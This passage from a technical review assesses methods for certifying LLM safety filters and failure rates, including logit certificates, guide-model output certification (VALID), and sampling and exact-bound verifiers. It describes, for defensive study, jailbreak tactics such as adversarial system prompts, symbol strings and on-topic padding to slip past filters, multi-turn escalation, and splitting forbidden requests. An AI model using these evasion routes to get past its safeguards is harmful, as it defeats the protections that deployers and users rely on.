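standard deviations below the mean. A Gaussian variable falls that low with a probability of about 0.00023. In 10,000 draws this should happen about 2.3 times, so a lowest score of 0.070 is unremarkable. A smaller s would fit less well. At 0.60, the same record would lie 4.3 standard deviations out, and a sample of this size would contain one that low less than a tenth of the time.

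Kezins and colleagues summarise the lowest scores for all three classifiers as a range, from 0.002 to 0.070, but their breakdown by model assigns 0.002 to GPT-2, so that score doesn't count against BERT's Gaussian. If it were BERT's, it would lie more than eight standard deviations below the mean, and the Gaussian would be untenable. A single Gaussian that matched GPT-2's two certified figures would put the score nearly five standard deviations from the mean, too far for a sample of 10,000. GPT-2's mixture has three components, one of which may be wide enough to cover the score, but two percentages aren't enough to tell.

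So the extreme end of BERT's fitted tail passes this check, though a single lowest score is weak evidence about the rest of the tail. A certified mass that rounds to 100% may still leave up to 0.5% of the fitted distribution, or 50 prompts in 10,000, below the threshold, where the filter misses them. The record that scored 0.070 is one such miss, so the pessimistic threshold rules out misses only among the 100 records used to set it.

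The fit looks worse in the middle of the curve. Under the Gaussian, BERT would flag 55% of harmful prompts at its optimal threshold, but it flagged 86 of the 100 test records. If the true rate were 55%, it would do that well far less than once in a million tests. Llama has a similar mismatch, since its threshold is the lowest score of 100 harmful records, yet under the mixture 20% of harmful prompts score below it. If the records came from the fitted distribution, the chance that none of the 100 would fall in that bottom 20% is 0.8^100, about two in ten billion.

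Either the 100 test records differ from the 10,000, or the fitted curves have the wrong shape. Skewed logits could produce BERT's mismatch, for example, if most harmful prompts scored moderately high and a minority scored very low. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would then place too many prompts just under the threshold. Counting how many of the 10,000 records clear each threshold would distinguish the two explanations.

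Results from image classifiers give some reason to doubt the shape of the fitted distribution. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the last-layer vectors of several classifiers with the Gaussians that a common detection method fits to them. In some models, such as SwinV2-B, the vectors varied in length much more than the fit predicted, and their coordinates had heavier tails. In another model, the Gaussian fitted fairly well. The quality of the fit therefore depends on the network, so a developer has to check it for each one.

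Müller and Hein rescale every vector to the same length, which brings the data closer to a Gaussian. This rescaling helps a detector but doesn't directly repair a certificate, because the filter's logit depends on the vector's length as well as its direction.

### What the 10,000 records represent

The ToxiGen records all concern hostility to minority groups, whereas the training collection covers 12 core categories and nine finer ones, including weapons, malware and self-harm. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that a category missing from the records gets no certificate, so a certified mass of 90% gives no guarantee about requests for malware, however common they are. The records are also a narrow sample of hate speech. Hartvigsen and colleagues found no slurs or swearwords in 98.2% of the statements, which average about 90 characters, much shorter than many jailbreak prompts.

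The labels are also uncertain, because ToxiGen labels each statement by the prompt that GPT-3 received, and the statement's toxicity did not always match the prompt's. In a small check by Hartvigsen and colleagues, human raters judged 67.7% of the statements generated normally from toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 40.3% of those generated by a procedure designed to fool a classifier. Some of a filter's apparent misses may therefore be correct decisions.

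How much this affects the certificates depends on what the filter receives. Kezins and colleagues print two of the harmful exchanges that got low scores. In one, the user lists insults about women and the reply is a harmless remark about news articles. A filter that judged only the reply would be right to pass it, but this would be a miss if the whole exchange counted.

For Llama, Kezins and colleagues made a further approximation. They used a diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the coordinates within each component as uncorrelated, because estimating a full matrix takes far more data points than the vector has coordinates. This can make the estimated variance of the logit too high or too low. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and weight 1, a diagonal model gives their sum a variance of 2, but the true variance is 3.8 if their correlation is 0.9 and 0.2 if it is −0.9.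 When the mean lies above the threshold, overstating the variance makes the certified mass too low, which is one possible explanation for Llama's 80%.

Kezins and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that the diagonal model may understate the spread of harmful prompts. They list this as a limit on scaling the method to large models, but it seems avoidable because P depends only on the logit. One could fit the mixture directly to the 10,000 logits, and the size of the covariance matrix would no longer matter.

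### Layers that the proof leaves out

Verifying only the last layer means taking the vectors as given. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) attempts the harder task of verifying a transformer-based toxicity detector from its input onwards, to prove that it still detects a toxic text after someone swaps words for synonyms. Kezins and colleagues avoided this because such proofs rely on approximations, and the errors build up across the layers of a large model until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

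The omitted layers matter most when they change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters with the same kind of linear head, attached to a general language model. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated release and kept the same head and threshold. In the worst case, the false refusal rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 comparisons, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the increase in false refusals.

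Shire and Kim measured harmless prompts, but the logits of harmful prompts can shift in the same way. A certificate computed from the old vectors would then no longer describe the filter, even though w, b and τ are unchanged. Recomputing it is easy if the developer has kept the harmful prompts. Shire and Kim's results also offer some support for describing logits by a mean and a spread. A model using only those two numbers for the harmless prompts accounted for the change in the false refusal rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had really changed.

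### Points that match no text

A harmful region in vector space contains infinitely many points, but only a finite number of prompts fit within a model's length limit. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, and note that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. A box could therefore pass verification without covering any new harmful prompt, or fail because of a corner that no prompt maps to. Sentences with a different meaning can also fall in the region. When Casadio and colleagues tried to collect rephrasings of a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one language model produced a question about whether someone enjoys conversation.

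Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. A vector that came from a prompt therefore identifies that prompt in principle. This means compression is not quite the obstacle to turning a counterexample back into a prompt, although Kezins and colleagues call this "fundamentally impossible" because one vector compresses the whole text.

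In practice this helps little with the boxes. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every position in the text, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. The worst corner of a box combines extreme coordinates and probably came from no prompt, so there is usually nothing to recover. The theorem also does not apply to BERT, because BERT is not a decoder-only model.

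The embedding gap is less of a problem for the mixture certificate. A random point from the mixture matches no text, but this doesn't matter as long as the logits of such points are distributed like the logits of real harmful prompts. A developer can test this on new prompts.

### The case against relying on red-teaming

Kezins and colleagues present their method as a remedy for the limits of red-teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that get past a filter. If they find none, they may have searched in the wrong places. The new method's calculation covers every point in a region or all the mass of a distribution, and anyone with the filter and the records can repeat it. The method requires no change to the filter, and Kezins and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the experiments takes about four hours of computing time on graphics processors. They conclude that a filter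 can do well in tests and still have failure regions that one can prove exist without writing any adversarial prompts.

The boxes prove that such regions exist in vector space. It is less clear whether they are gaps that red-teaming would miss, because the only failures that Kezins and colleagues could show as text came from running the filters on known records. A prompt found by red-teaming is also more useful to a developer, who can read it, decide whether it is really harmful and add it to the training data. A developer can't do any of this with a corner of a box. Kezins and colleagues see some safety in this, since an attacker can't easily use the corner either.

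There is a stronger case that the mixture adds something, because it assigns probability to harmful prompts that nobody has written yet. If BERT misses 45% of hateful prompts like those in ToxiGen, then a test in which it caught 86 out of 100 was badly misleading, and computing the certificate revealed the problem. To confirm this, someone would have to collect new prompts of the same kind and find that BERT misses nearly half.

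## Bounding outputs with a model of permitted text

The Gaussian certificates started from examples of harmful prompts, but a certificate can also start from harmless examples, as density detectors do. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, take this approach with chatbots that have one narrow purpose, and limit what the chatbots can output, whatever the prompt. In their example, a health service's chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud but complies once the user adds a string of odd symbols to the request. They train a small language model on permitted answers, rather than trying to model such tricks, and block any answer that is much more probable under the chatbot than under the small model.

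### Atomic and domain certificates

Emde and colleagues sort all possible strings of text into three groups. The target domain contains the answers that the developer wants. The forbidden set, F, contains off-topic answers that pose some risk. The remaining strings are off-topic but harmless, such as "The sky is blue" three times in a row. To decide whether an off-topic string belongs in F, they suggest asking whether an attacker would want it and whether it could hurt anyone. A recipe for tax fraud belongs in F on both counts. A love poem hurts nobody, but a developer might still forbid it because requests for poems use computing capacity.

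Let L(y|x) be the probability that the language model L answers the prompt x with exactly the string y. There are two kinds of certificate:

- L has an atomic certificate for y, with bound ε_y, if L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.
- L has a domain certificate for F, with bound ε, if L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every string y in F.

"Every prompt" includes prompts that an attacker has optimised, so both certificates are worst-case over inputs. The probability comes only from the model's random sampling.

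An ordinary language model L has no useful certificate, because a prompt that tells it to repeat y can make almost any y likely. Ideally, the developer would compare L with an oracle, a generator that produces on-topic text and gives every string in the forbidden set F zero probability. If L(y|x) never exceeded some fixed multiple of the oracle's probability, L could never produce a forbidden string. Since nobody has such an oracle, Emde and colleagues replace it with a guide model, G, trained using only on-topic text. G computes the probability of an answer without taking the prompt as input, so an attacker can't change G(y) for a given y by rewording the prompt.

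### The VALID algorithm

Their algorithm, VALID (short for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), combines the two models:

1. L samples an answer y to the prompt x. Let N be its length in tokens.
2. VALID returns y if log₂[L(y|x)/G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
3. Otherwise, VALID discards y and asks L for another answer. After T failed rounds it abstains.

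The quantity in step 2 is a likelihood ratio like those used to detect unusual inputs, but here it also yields a proof. Take any prompt x and any answer y. If y fails the test, VALID never returns it. If y passes, rearranging the test gives

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

L proposes y with probability L(y|x) in each round that takes place, so the probability that VALID returns y in a given round is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T rounds. Writing M for the combined system, this gives

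M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side does not contain x, so it is an atomic certificate for y. Its largest value over F is a domain certificate.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with made-up probabilities. L gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The log ratio is then 1 bit per token for the on-topic answer and 3.32 bits for the off-topic one, so a threshold of k = 2 separates them. For an off-topic answer of 20 tokens and a single round, the bound is 2^40 × 0.01^20, or about 10^-28, compared with L's own probability of 10^-20. For an on-topic answer of the same length, the bound is about 10^-14, which is looser than L's own probability and so doesn't restrict that answer.

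A prompt that makes a forbidden answer more likely can also cause VALID to reject it. Suppose the forbidden answer is "The cow drinks milk". If the attacker orders L to repeat the sentence, L becomes very likely to produce it, so the ratio is high and VALID rejects it. If the attacker instead asks vaguely which animal drinks milk, L is much less likely to give that exact sentence, but VALID may accept it when it does. To get one particular string, the attacker must raise its probability under L without exceeding 2^(kN) × G(y), and even a perfect attack can't exceed the certified bound. Emde and colleagues think attacking VALID is harder than attacking L directly, partly because G would usually be private.

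### Tests on plays, news and medicine

Emde and colleagues built three systems, each with a guide that they trained from scratch:

| Target domain | Model L | Parameters in G | Off-topic test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million | Film reviews, an old Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | Articles on other subjects, plus the Shakespeare test's off-topic text |
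| Medical question answering | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers from SQuAD, a general question-answering collection, without its medical categories |

With k set so that VALID refused 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic answers in each domain had atomic certificates below 10^-10.

The strictness of that figure depends on the answer's length. In the first two domains, answers were 128 tokens long, so a bound of 10^-10 still allows an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.84 per token. L would exceed that average only if a prompt almost completely determined the text. The medical test used shorter off-topic answers, and the certificates separated them less clearly from on-topic ones. When Emde and colleagues resampled the medical data so that both groups had similar lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens, the separation improved greatly.

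They also compared each certificate with the probability that L gave the same answer after an ordinary prompt. The certificate was about 24 orders of magnitude lower for the median off-topic medical answer, and at least six orders lower for 99% of these answers. The comparison probably understates the protection, because an attacker's prompt could raise L's probability well above its ordinary value.

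Domain certificates are much weaker, because they depend on the worst string in the test set. In the medical system, a domain certificate of 10^-5 came with a false refusal rate of 15%. To measure the effect on usefulness, Emde and colleagues used PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical research questions. They counted a question as correct only if L chose the right short answer (yes, no or maybe) and VALID also accepted the benchmark's full-sentence answer. L alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10^-5 and to 47.7% with 10^-10, so at the stricter setting VALID rejected the benchmark's answer to about a third of the questions that L got right.

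Extra rounds recover some of the refused answers. With five rounds instead of one, the false refusal rate roughly halved for thresholds above 2, while the bound increased only fivefold. This depends on L giving varied answers, since an answer that fails the test will fail again if L repeats it.

### One string and all its variants

A deployer wants to know how likely the chatbot is to give tax fraud advice in any wording. An answer with 40 places where either of two phrases would work has 2^40 versions, or about 10^12. If the probability of each version is bounded by 10^-10, the bounds add up to about 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A system could give tax fraud advice in reply to every prompt and still have a domain certificate of 10^-12, as long as it chose evenly among 10^12 versions.

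Emde and colleagues point out that summing the atomic certificates over the forbidden set F would bound its total probability. They consider this sum intractable because the number of strings grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe F precisely. They therefore define the domain certificate by the worst single string in F.

They seem to overlook this in their example. A deployer handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one response from a forbidden dataset per year, and they recommend a domain certificate of about 10^-9. Ten requests per second is about 315 million per year, so one response per year is a rate of 3.2 × 10^-9. The recommended certificate is therefore sufficient for a single string, which would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. If the dataset contains 10,000 strings, each with a bound of 10^-9, the limit rises to about 3,150 forbidden responses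 a year, or almost nine a day.

For a finite dataset, the developer can easily fix this by requiring that the atomic certificates already computed for each string add up to less than 3.2 × 10^-9. Most certificates will be far smaller than the largest, so their sum may be much smaller than 10,000 times the maximum. But the sum still leaves out every wording that isn't in the dataset.

A different threshold can bound the probability of a whole set of outputs. VALID's test comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which aims to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. The paper compares the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question, and requires the model's probability for every output, whatever its length, to be at most 2^k times the safe model's. Because this factor is the same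 for every output, the inequality can be summed over any set of outputs. The set's probability is therefore at most 2^k times its probability under the safe model, however many outputs it contains.

The same argument works for VALID if a fixed threshold K replaces kN:

M(F|x) ≤ T × 2^K × G(F),

where G(F) is the probability that the guide itself would write something forbidden. Emde and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold because log ratios grow with length even for good answers. In their illustration, K = 20 would reject every on-topic answer longer than 20 tokens and accept off-topic answers of up to six.

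A threshold that grows with length keeps long answers usable, but the factor 2^(kN) quickly becomes very large. In the medical test, the threshold that best separated on-topic from off-topic answers was k = 5.35. For a 20-token answer, the factor is then about 10^32, so a set-level bound would be informative only if G produced forbidden answers of that length with a probability below 10^-32. Sampling could not feasibly confirm this, since even showing that G(F) is below 10^-9 would take about three billion samples from G without a forbidden one.

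Because the threshold grows with each token, an answer can also include off-topic text if it has enough on-topic text. In the illustration with k = 2, each token adds 2 bits to the allowance, while an on-topic token uses 1 bit and an off-topic token uses 3.32. An answer with 133 on-topic tokens and 100 off-topic ones uses 465 of its 466 bits, so VALID returns it. Suppose a prompt makes L write only such answers, choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The system then goes off topic every time, even though each of the 10^233 possible answers has a probability of 10^-233 and is within its certificate.

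*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) also bounds the risk for any set of unsafe outputs, but it uses several models when answering. It assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to accept it if at least s of the models give it a similar probability. It abstains after R failed rounds. The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, if s is three and three of five models each write malicious code once in a million answers, ten rounds give a risk of at most one in 100,000.

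This bound needs no description of the unsafe set, but unlike G, the models all receive the prompt. A jailbreak that works on all of them would defeat the bound. Kalai and colleagues consider their method better suited to backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models. The algorithm also abstains often if safe models rarely give similar probabilities to the same answer.

Some bounds limit the average log ratio instead of its maximum, which makes them weaker for rare events. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) blend a capable model with a trusted one, token by token, keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trusted model within a budget for the whole answer. They suggest that the method could be used wherever a capable model has to stay close to a trusted one. Suppose the budget is 10 bits and the trusted model produces forbidden text with probability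 2^-100. A 10-bit limit on every output's log ratio would keep the blended model's probability of producing forbidden text below 2^-90, but a 10-bit limit on the average allows a probability of about 10%. He and colleagues set the budget per token, so it also grows with the maximum length of the answer.

All these bounds apply to one response at a time. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that a model can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' condition and still let a user recover training data verbatim, a few bits per prompt. A chatbot user could likewise split a forbidden request across several prompts.

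### Dependence on the guide model

VALID's inequality holds for any guide model G, even a badly trained one, because it uses the probabilities that G actually computes. A poor G causes false refusals if it gives too little probability to permitted answers, and loose certificates if it gives too much to forbidden ones. By contrast, a Gaussian mixture that fits harmful prompts badly can produce an incorrect failure rate.

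False refusals are easy to notice. Emde and colleagues also tested their medical system on MMLU-Med, a set of exam questions on medicine and related subjects. With k set for a domain certificate of 1, which rules nothing out, the score had already fallen to 37.1%, and at 10^-10 it was 14.1%. The guide was trained on PubMedQA and treated many exam answers more like off-topic text. Emde and colleagues expect that training it on exam questions would help. The guide's size also matters, though less clearly. A guide with 27 million parameters did much worse than one with 60 million, but the results for 60 million and 184 million were mixed.

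Loose certificates are harder to spot because the developer computes certificates only for a finite dataset that represents F. The domain certificate is the maximum over that dataset, and a sample gives little information about the maximum of a much larger set. If 1,000 independently drawn forbidden answers all have certificates below 10^-5, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of answers from the same source have looser ones. The sample doesn't limit how loose those certificates could be, and other kinds of forbidden answers may have loose certificates more often.

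The tests show signs of such outliers. In the news data, the most probable strings under both models were repetitive, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" over and over, so Emde and colleagues reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum. They reasonably regard such strings as harmless. In the medical test, they removed SQuAD answers that weren't clearly off-topic, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on answers of at least ten tokens. These choices make the labels cleaner, but they also remove some of the short, ambiguous answers for which the certificates are weakest.

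Emde and colleagues describe a failure case with such an answer. A tax chatbot can properly reply "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The same reply to a question about how often to shower is off-topic and bad advice, but G gives it the same probability because G doesn't take the prompt as input. They propose training L to be explicit and repeat the word "shower" in its answer. That would help with ordinary users, but an attacker could ask for a short answer, and the certificate doesn't guarantee that L will answer as it was trained to.

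Lack of context also limits what the guide can check within its own subject. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that G may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and say that VALID probably can't align a model, only "shush" it. A medical chatbot that recommends twenty tablets instead of two is still on topic, so VALID is unlikely to give a small certificate for the wrong dose.

Emde and colleagues also consider strings of symbols to which G wrongly gives a high probability. An attacker might find such a string and tell L to repeat it before explaining how to build a bomb. They reply that the attacker would have no access to G or its scores, and would learn only whether VALID accepted each answer. They add that G, which has never been trained on bomb-making, is extremely unlikely to produce coherent instructions. This is a good reason to expect G(y) to be small, but L writes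 the instructions, and VALID compares the two models over the whole answer. The high probability of the symbols could therefore partly offset the low probability of the instructions, just as on-topic padding could.

Even with these problems, the certificate doesn't depend on which prompts people send, so a new jailbreak can't invalidate it and the developer doesn't have to collect or predict attacks. It depends on how much probability G assigns to forbidden answers, which the developer can check only for the answers in the dataset.

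## Estimating failure rates over a chosen distribution of prompts

VALID's bounds hold for every prompt, but each one covers a single exact answer, so they don't show how often a chatbot will do harm. To estimate a failure rate, a tester has to decide which prompts count. In statistical certification, the tester specifies a distribution of prompts, draws a random sample from it, and computes an interval for the failure rate, as in the test of a filter on 300 attacks. This works on any model the tester can query, including commercial ones whose internals are secret.

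### Programs that generate prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues designed a language called Lumos. A Lumos program picks nodes at random from its graph, inserts their text into a template, sends the resulting prompt to the model and passes the response to a judge. Each run produces one observation, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Lumos repeats the run as many times as the tester asks and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the results.

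One of their examples recreates a test of multi-turn conversations that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025. The nodes are questions that seek harmful information, and an edge joins two questions with closely related meanings. A three-turn test has four steps:

1. Pick a question at random and ask it.
2. Pick one of its neighbours at random and ask that, with the conversation so far placed in front of it.
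3. Move to a neighbour of the second question, skipping any question already used, and ask that in the same way.
4. Count the conversation as safe only if the judge passes all three responses.

Following the edges keeps the conversation coherent. In another version, the program moves to a neighbour less similar to the attacker's goal if the model refuses, and to a more similar one if the model complies. This imitates an attacker who backs off after a refusal and then tries again, but the strategy is still part of the program and does not improve during the test.

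Chaudhary and colleagues require that judges and other outside tools keep no memory between runs and never change, so that the runs are independent and drawn from one distribution. An AI judge, for instance, must start a new session for each run. A company that updated its model halfway through the test would break the same condition.

The choice of graph can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a graph has 100 questions, and one of them reliably draws a harmful response. That question opens 1% of conversations. If someone adds nine paraphrases that work equally well, the ten versions together open 10 conversations in 109, or about 9%. The measured failure rate rises even though neither the model nor its users have changed.

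Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to test models that interpret images for self-driving cars. For right turns in rainy weather, they certified that the model Qwen-VL gives a safe response at most 10% of the time. Individual runs also revealed specific failures. In one, another model, Llava, suggested driving ahead despite a nearby road barrier. Lumos relies on outside tools to produce the images and can't check that an image shows the scene specified in the program, so the certificate covers the images the tools actually made.

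Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certification "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments" and say that major companies have already adopted it, citing Amazon. Amazon's technical report on its Nova 2 models, probably the document they mean, supports a weaker claim. Amazon lists QRLLM, a certification framework for catastrophic risks in multi-turn conversations, among the benchmarks it built with partners. That description fits the method of Wang and colleagues. Amazon reports "strong performance", but the passage gives no bound, sample size or confidence level. Amazon evidently used a certification benchmark, but the passage does not show that a certified bound influenced a decision to release a model.

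### Exact bounds for each prompt

A tester with the model's weights can do better than sampling its answers. The verifier in *BEAVER* computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt breaks a rule. It builds a tree of possible answers in which each branch adds one token. The probability of the text so far is the product of the token probabilities along its path. At each step, the verifier takes the most probable text it has not yet processed. If the text is unfinished, the verifier runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If the text is complete, the verifier uses the oracle to check whether it breaks the rule.

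Suppose after a few hundred steps, complete answers that obey the rule account for 70% of the probability and complete answers that break it account for 12%. The remaining 18% belongs to texts the verifier has not resolved. The probability of a violation is then between 12% and 30%. These limits need no confidence level because the calculation is deterministic, and they are correct whenever the verifier stops. *BEAVER* also contains a proof that no method of this kind can resolve every text above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

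In the experiments, a prompt counts as "risky" if the probability of a violation exceeds 10%, so the prompt in this example is risky however the last 18% turns out. The experiments covered five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a basic request with an adversarial system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), such as an order to adopt a jailbreak persona. For each task, 300 random combinations gave a lower bound on the share of all combinations that are risky.

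| Task | What counts as a violation | Longest answer | Risky prompts, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The answer contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron company's leaked messages | 16 tokens | At least 42% for every model |
| Code | The completed code matches a rule for insecure code | 32 tokens | At least 27% for every model, and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Toxicity | A classifier gives any part of the answer, read from the start, a score of 0.5 or more | 32 tokens | At least 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B and 83–90% for the other three |

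The paper's introduction gives the 42% figure for all tasks and all models, but the detailed results support it only for privacy. The figure is a share of prompts, not the probability of a leak. If at least 42% of prompts have more than a 10% chance of producing a listed address, the average chance over all prompts is above 4.2%. Chaudhary and colleagues combined the same verifier with Lumos and reported that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. This 24% is a probability of a leak, so it is not directly comparable with the 42%.

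The privacy rule may also count some correct guesses. Each prompt shows the model five people's names and email addresses from one domain, then asks for a sixth person's address. A model that works out the format could produce a real address that it never memorised.

The 300 prompts give a much less precise estimate of how many prompts are not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the verifier found 54 risky prompts and 142 safe ones, and couldn't classify the other 104. The 95% interval for the risky share runs from 14%, if all 104 are safe, to about 58%, if all are risky. Most of that range comes from the unclassified prompts, and a larger sample would not reduce their share.

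Checking every prompt in the distribution would remove the sampling error. The privacy and toxicity tasks each have 50 basic requests, with 100 to 200 system prompts per request, so each distribution contains 5,000 to 10,000 prompts. The verifier handled 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, and at that rate it could check either distribution in full in at most about 14 hours. The result would need no confidence level, but the prompts would be no more representative of real use.

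On toxicity, *BEAVER* reports that its verifier identifies up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the sampling method also had to give guaranteed limits. It added up the probabilities of the distinct answers it drew, which is slow when a model can phrase an answer in many ways. A tester who accepted 95% confidence for each prompt could instead count the toxic answers in a sample. If 14 of 20 were toxic, the lower limit on the probability of a toxic answer would be 49%, far above the 10% threshold. With answers of up to 32 tokens, this takes at most 640 runs of the model, about the same as the 595 that the verifier averaged on Gemma-3-12B. The verifier's advantage over counting is certainty about each prompt, which requires access to the model's weights.

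### Proving danger and proving safety

Few ordinary users write jailbreak personas, so the 42% would be a poor forecast of leaks in everyday use. It still proves that some prompts often make the model leak addresses, and that such prompts are common among prompts of this type. An upper bound on failures estimated from one distribution of prompts may not hold for another.

Suppose a share w of real prompts comes from the tested distribution and the rest comes from elsewhere. If the failure rate on the tested distribution is at least L, the real rate is at least wL. If the tested rate is at most U, the real rate is at most

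wU + (1 − w),

because every untested prompt might fail. When w is 1%, a lower bound of 40% still guarantees a real failure rate of 0.4%, whereas an upper bound of 1% allows a real rate of 99%. Even when w is 90%, an upper bound of 1% allows a real rate of 10.9%. A tester can therefore prove danger with an artificial set of prompts, but an upper bound reassures only to the extent that the prompts cover real use.

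A lower bound on the failure rate is alarming only if someone can send the prompts used to estimate it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write its system prompt, so the adversarial system prompts in *BEAVER* are a realistic concern for such models. On a hosted service, the operator usually writes the system prompt, so a user may be unable to trigger a failure that depends on a malicious one.

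Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers to one prompt for harmful ones. They compare the model's internal activations with those for known harmful answers, follow the most promising branches and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. If the comparison guides the search poorly, it wastes computing time but can't make the total too large, so the total is always a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer.

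Researchers asked the model Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three acids. In one setting, they searched through possible answers and proved that the probability of harm was at least 2.3 × 10^-14. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer and gave an interval of 0 to 26% for that probability. If the true probability equalled the lower bound, and users sent this prompt a billion times a day, Phi-4 would give one harmful answer about every 120 years. The true probability may be far higher, but this bound alone doesn't show a practical danger. The search is more useful for finding harmful answers, which a developer could use in further training. In one experiment, it found a rare opening token after which the model gave harmful answers.

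*BEAVER* objects that a one-sided bound of this kind can never show that a model is safe. Its own verifier can certify a prompt as safe, but only in the sense that at most 10% of answers break the rule. A company that receives a million harmful requests a day would want a far stricter limit, and the verifier can't certify a limit smaller than the probability it leaves unresolved, which averaged 22% for Qwen3-4B on toxicity.

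### Randomness in prompts and in answers

An overall failure rate averages over both the random choice of prompt and the random choice of the model's answer. Let r(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x harmfully. The overall rate is the average of r(x) over the chosen distribution. A tester who samples one answer per prompt can estimate that average, but not how r(x) varies between prompts.

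A 1% failure rate could mean that every prompt fails 1% of the time, so someone who sent the same prompt ten times would have a 9.6% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. It could also mean that one prompt in a hundred always fails and the others never do. Repeating a prompt would then make no difference, but an attacker who found one of the failing prompts could get a harmful answer every time.

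The variation in r(x) also affects how much a tester learns from a test. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, ten answers to each of 30 prompts provide no more information than one answer to each, so the tester has 30 independent observations rather than 300. Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts addresses a less extreme form of the same problem.

Repeated sampling shows that many apparently safe prompts have a small but positive r(x). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the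 figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repeated sampling can also change how the models rank, so a test with one answer per prompt may not identify the safer model.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They push the model's internal activations towards compliance, which creates an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, suppose 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. The estimate for the original model is

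250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500 = 0.0001,

or one harmful answer in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to expect even one.

This estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single run can be much too low if the original model can produce a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely produces. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the original model's token probabilities into the unsafe version's. Their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Nazeri and colleagues correctly object that such estimates come with no guarantee, but a good estimate of 10^-4 is often more useful than a guaranteed lower bound of 10^-14.

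Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but one paraphrase raised it to 19%. An exact bound for a single prompt, from either Nazeri and colleagues or *BEAVER*, therefore gives very little information about other ways of asking for the same thing.

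Reasoning models add another source of randomness because they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *BEAVER* tests whether the answer follows the chain by computing bounds for answers after chains sampled from two reasoning models. When the code drafted in the chain was secure, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, a risk that a judge who read only the reasoning would miss.

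### Errors in the judge

Chaudhary and colleagues describe improving judges as a separate line of research, and *BEAVER* argues that an unreliable oracle would undermine ordinary benchmarks just as much. Both positions are reasonable for people who build verifiers, but they don't help someone who wants to use the resulting number.

Judge errors have the same asymmetry. False alarms can make a lower bound on failures too high, but a person can correct this by reading the flagged answers. Failures that the judge misses are never flagged for review, so an upper bound can stay too low without anyone noticing.

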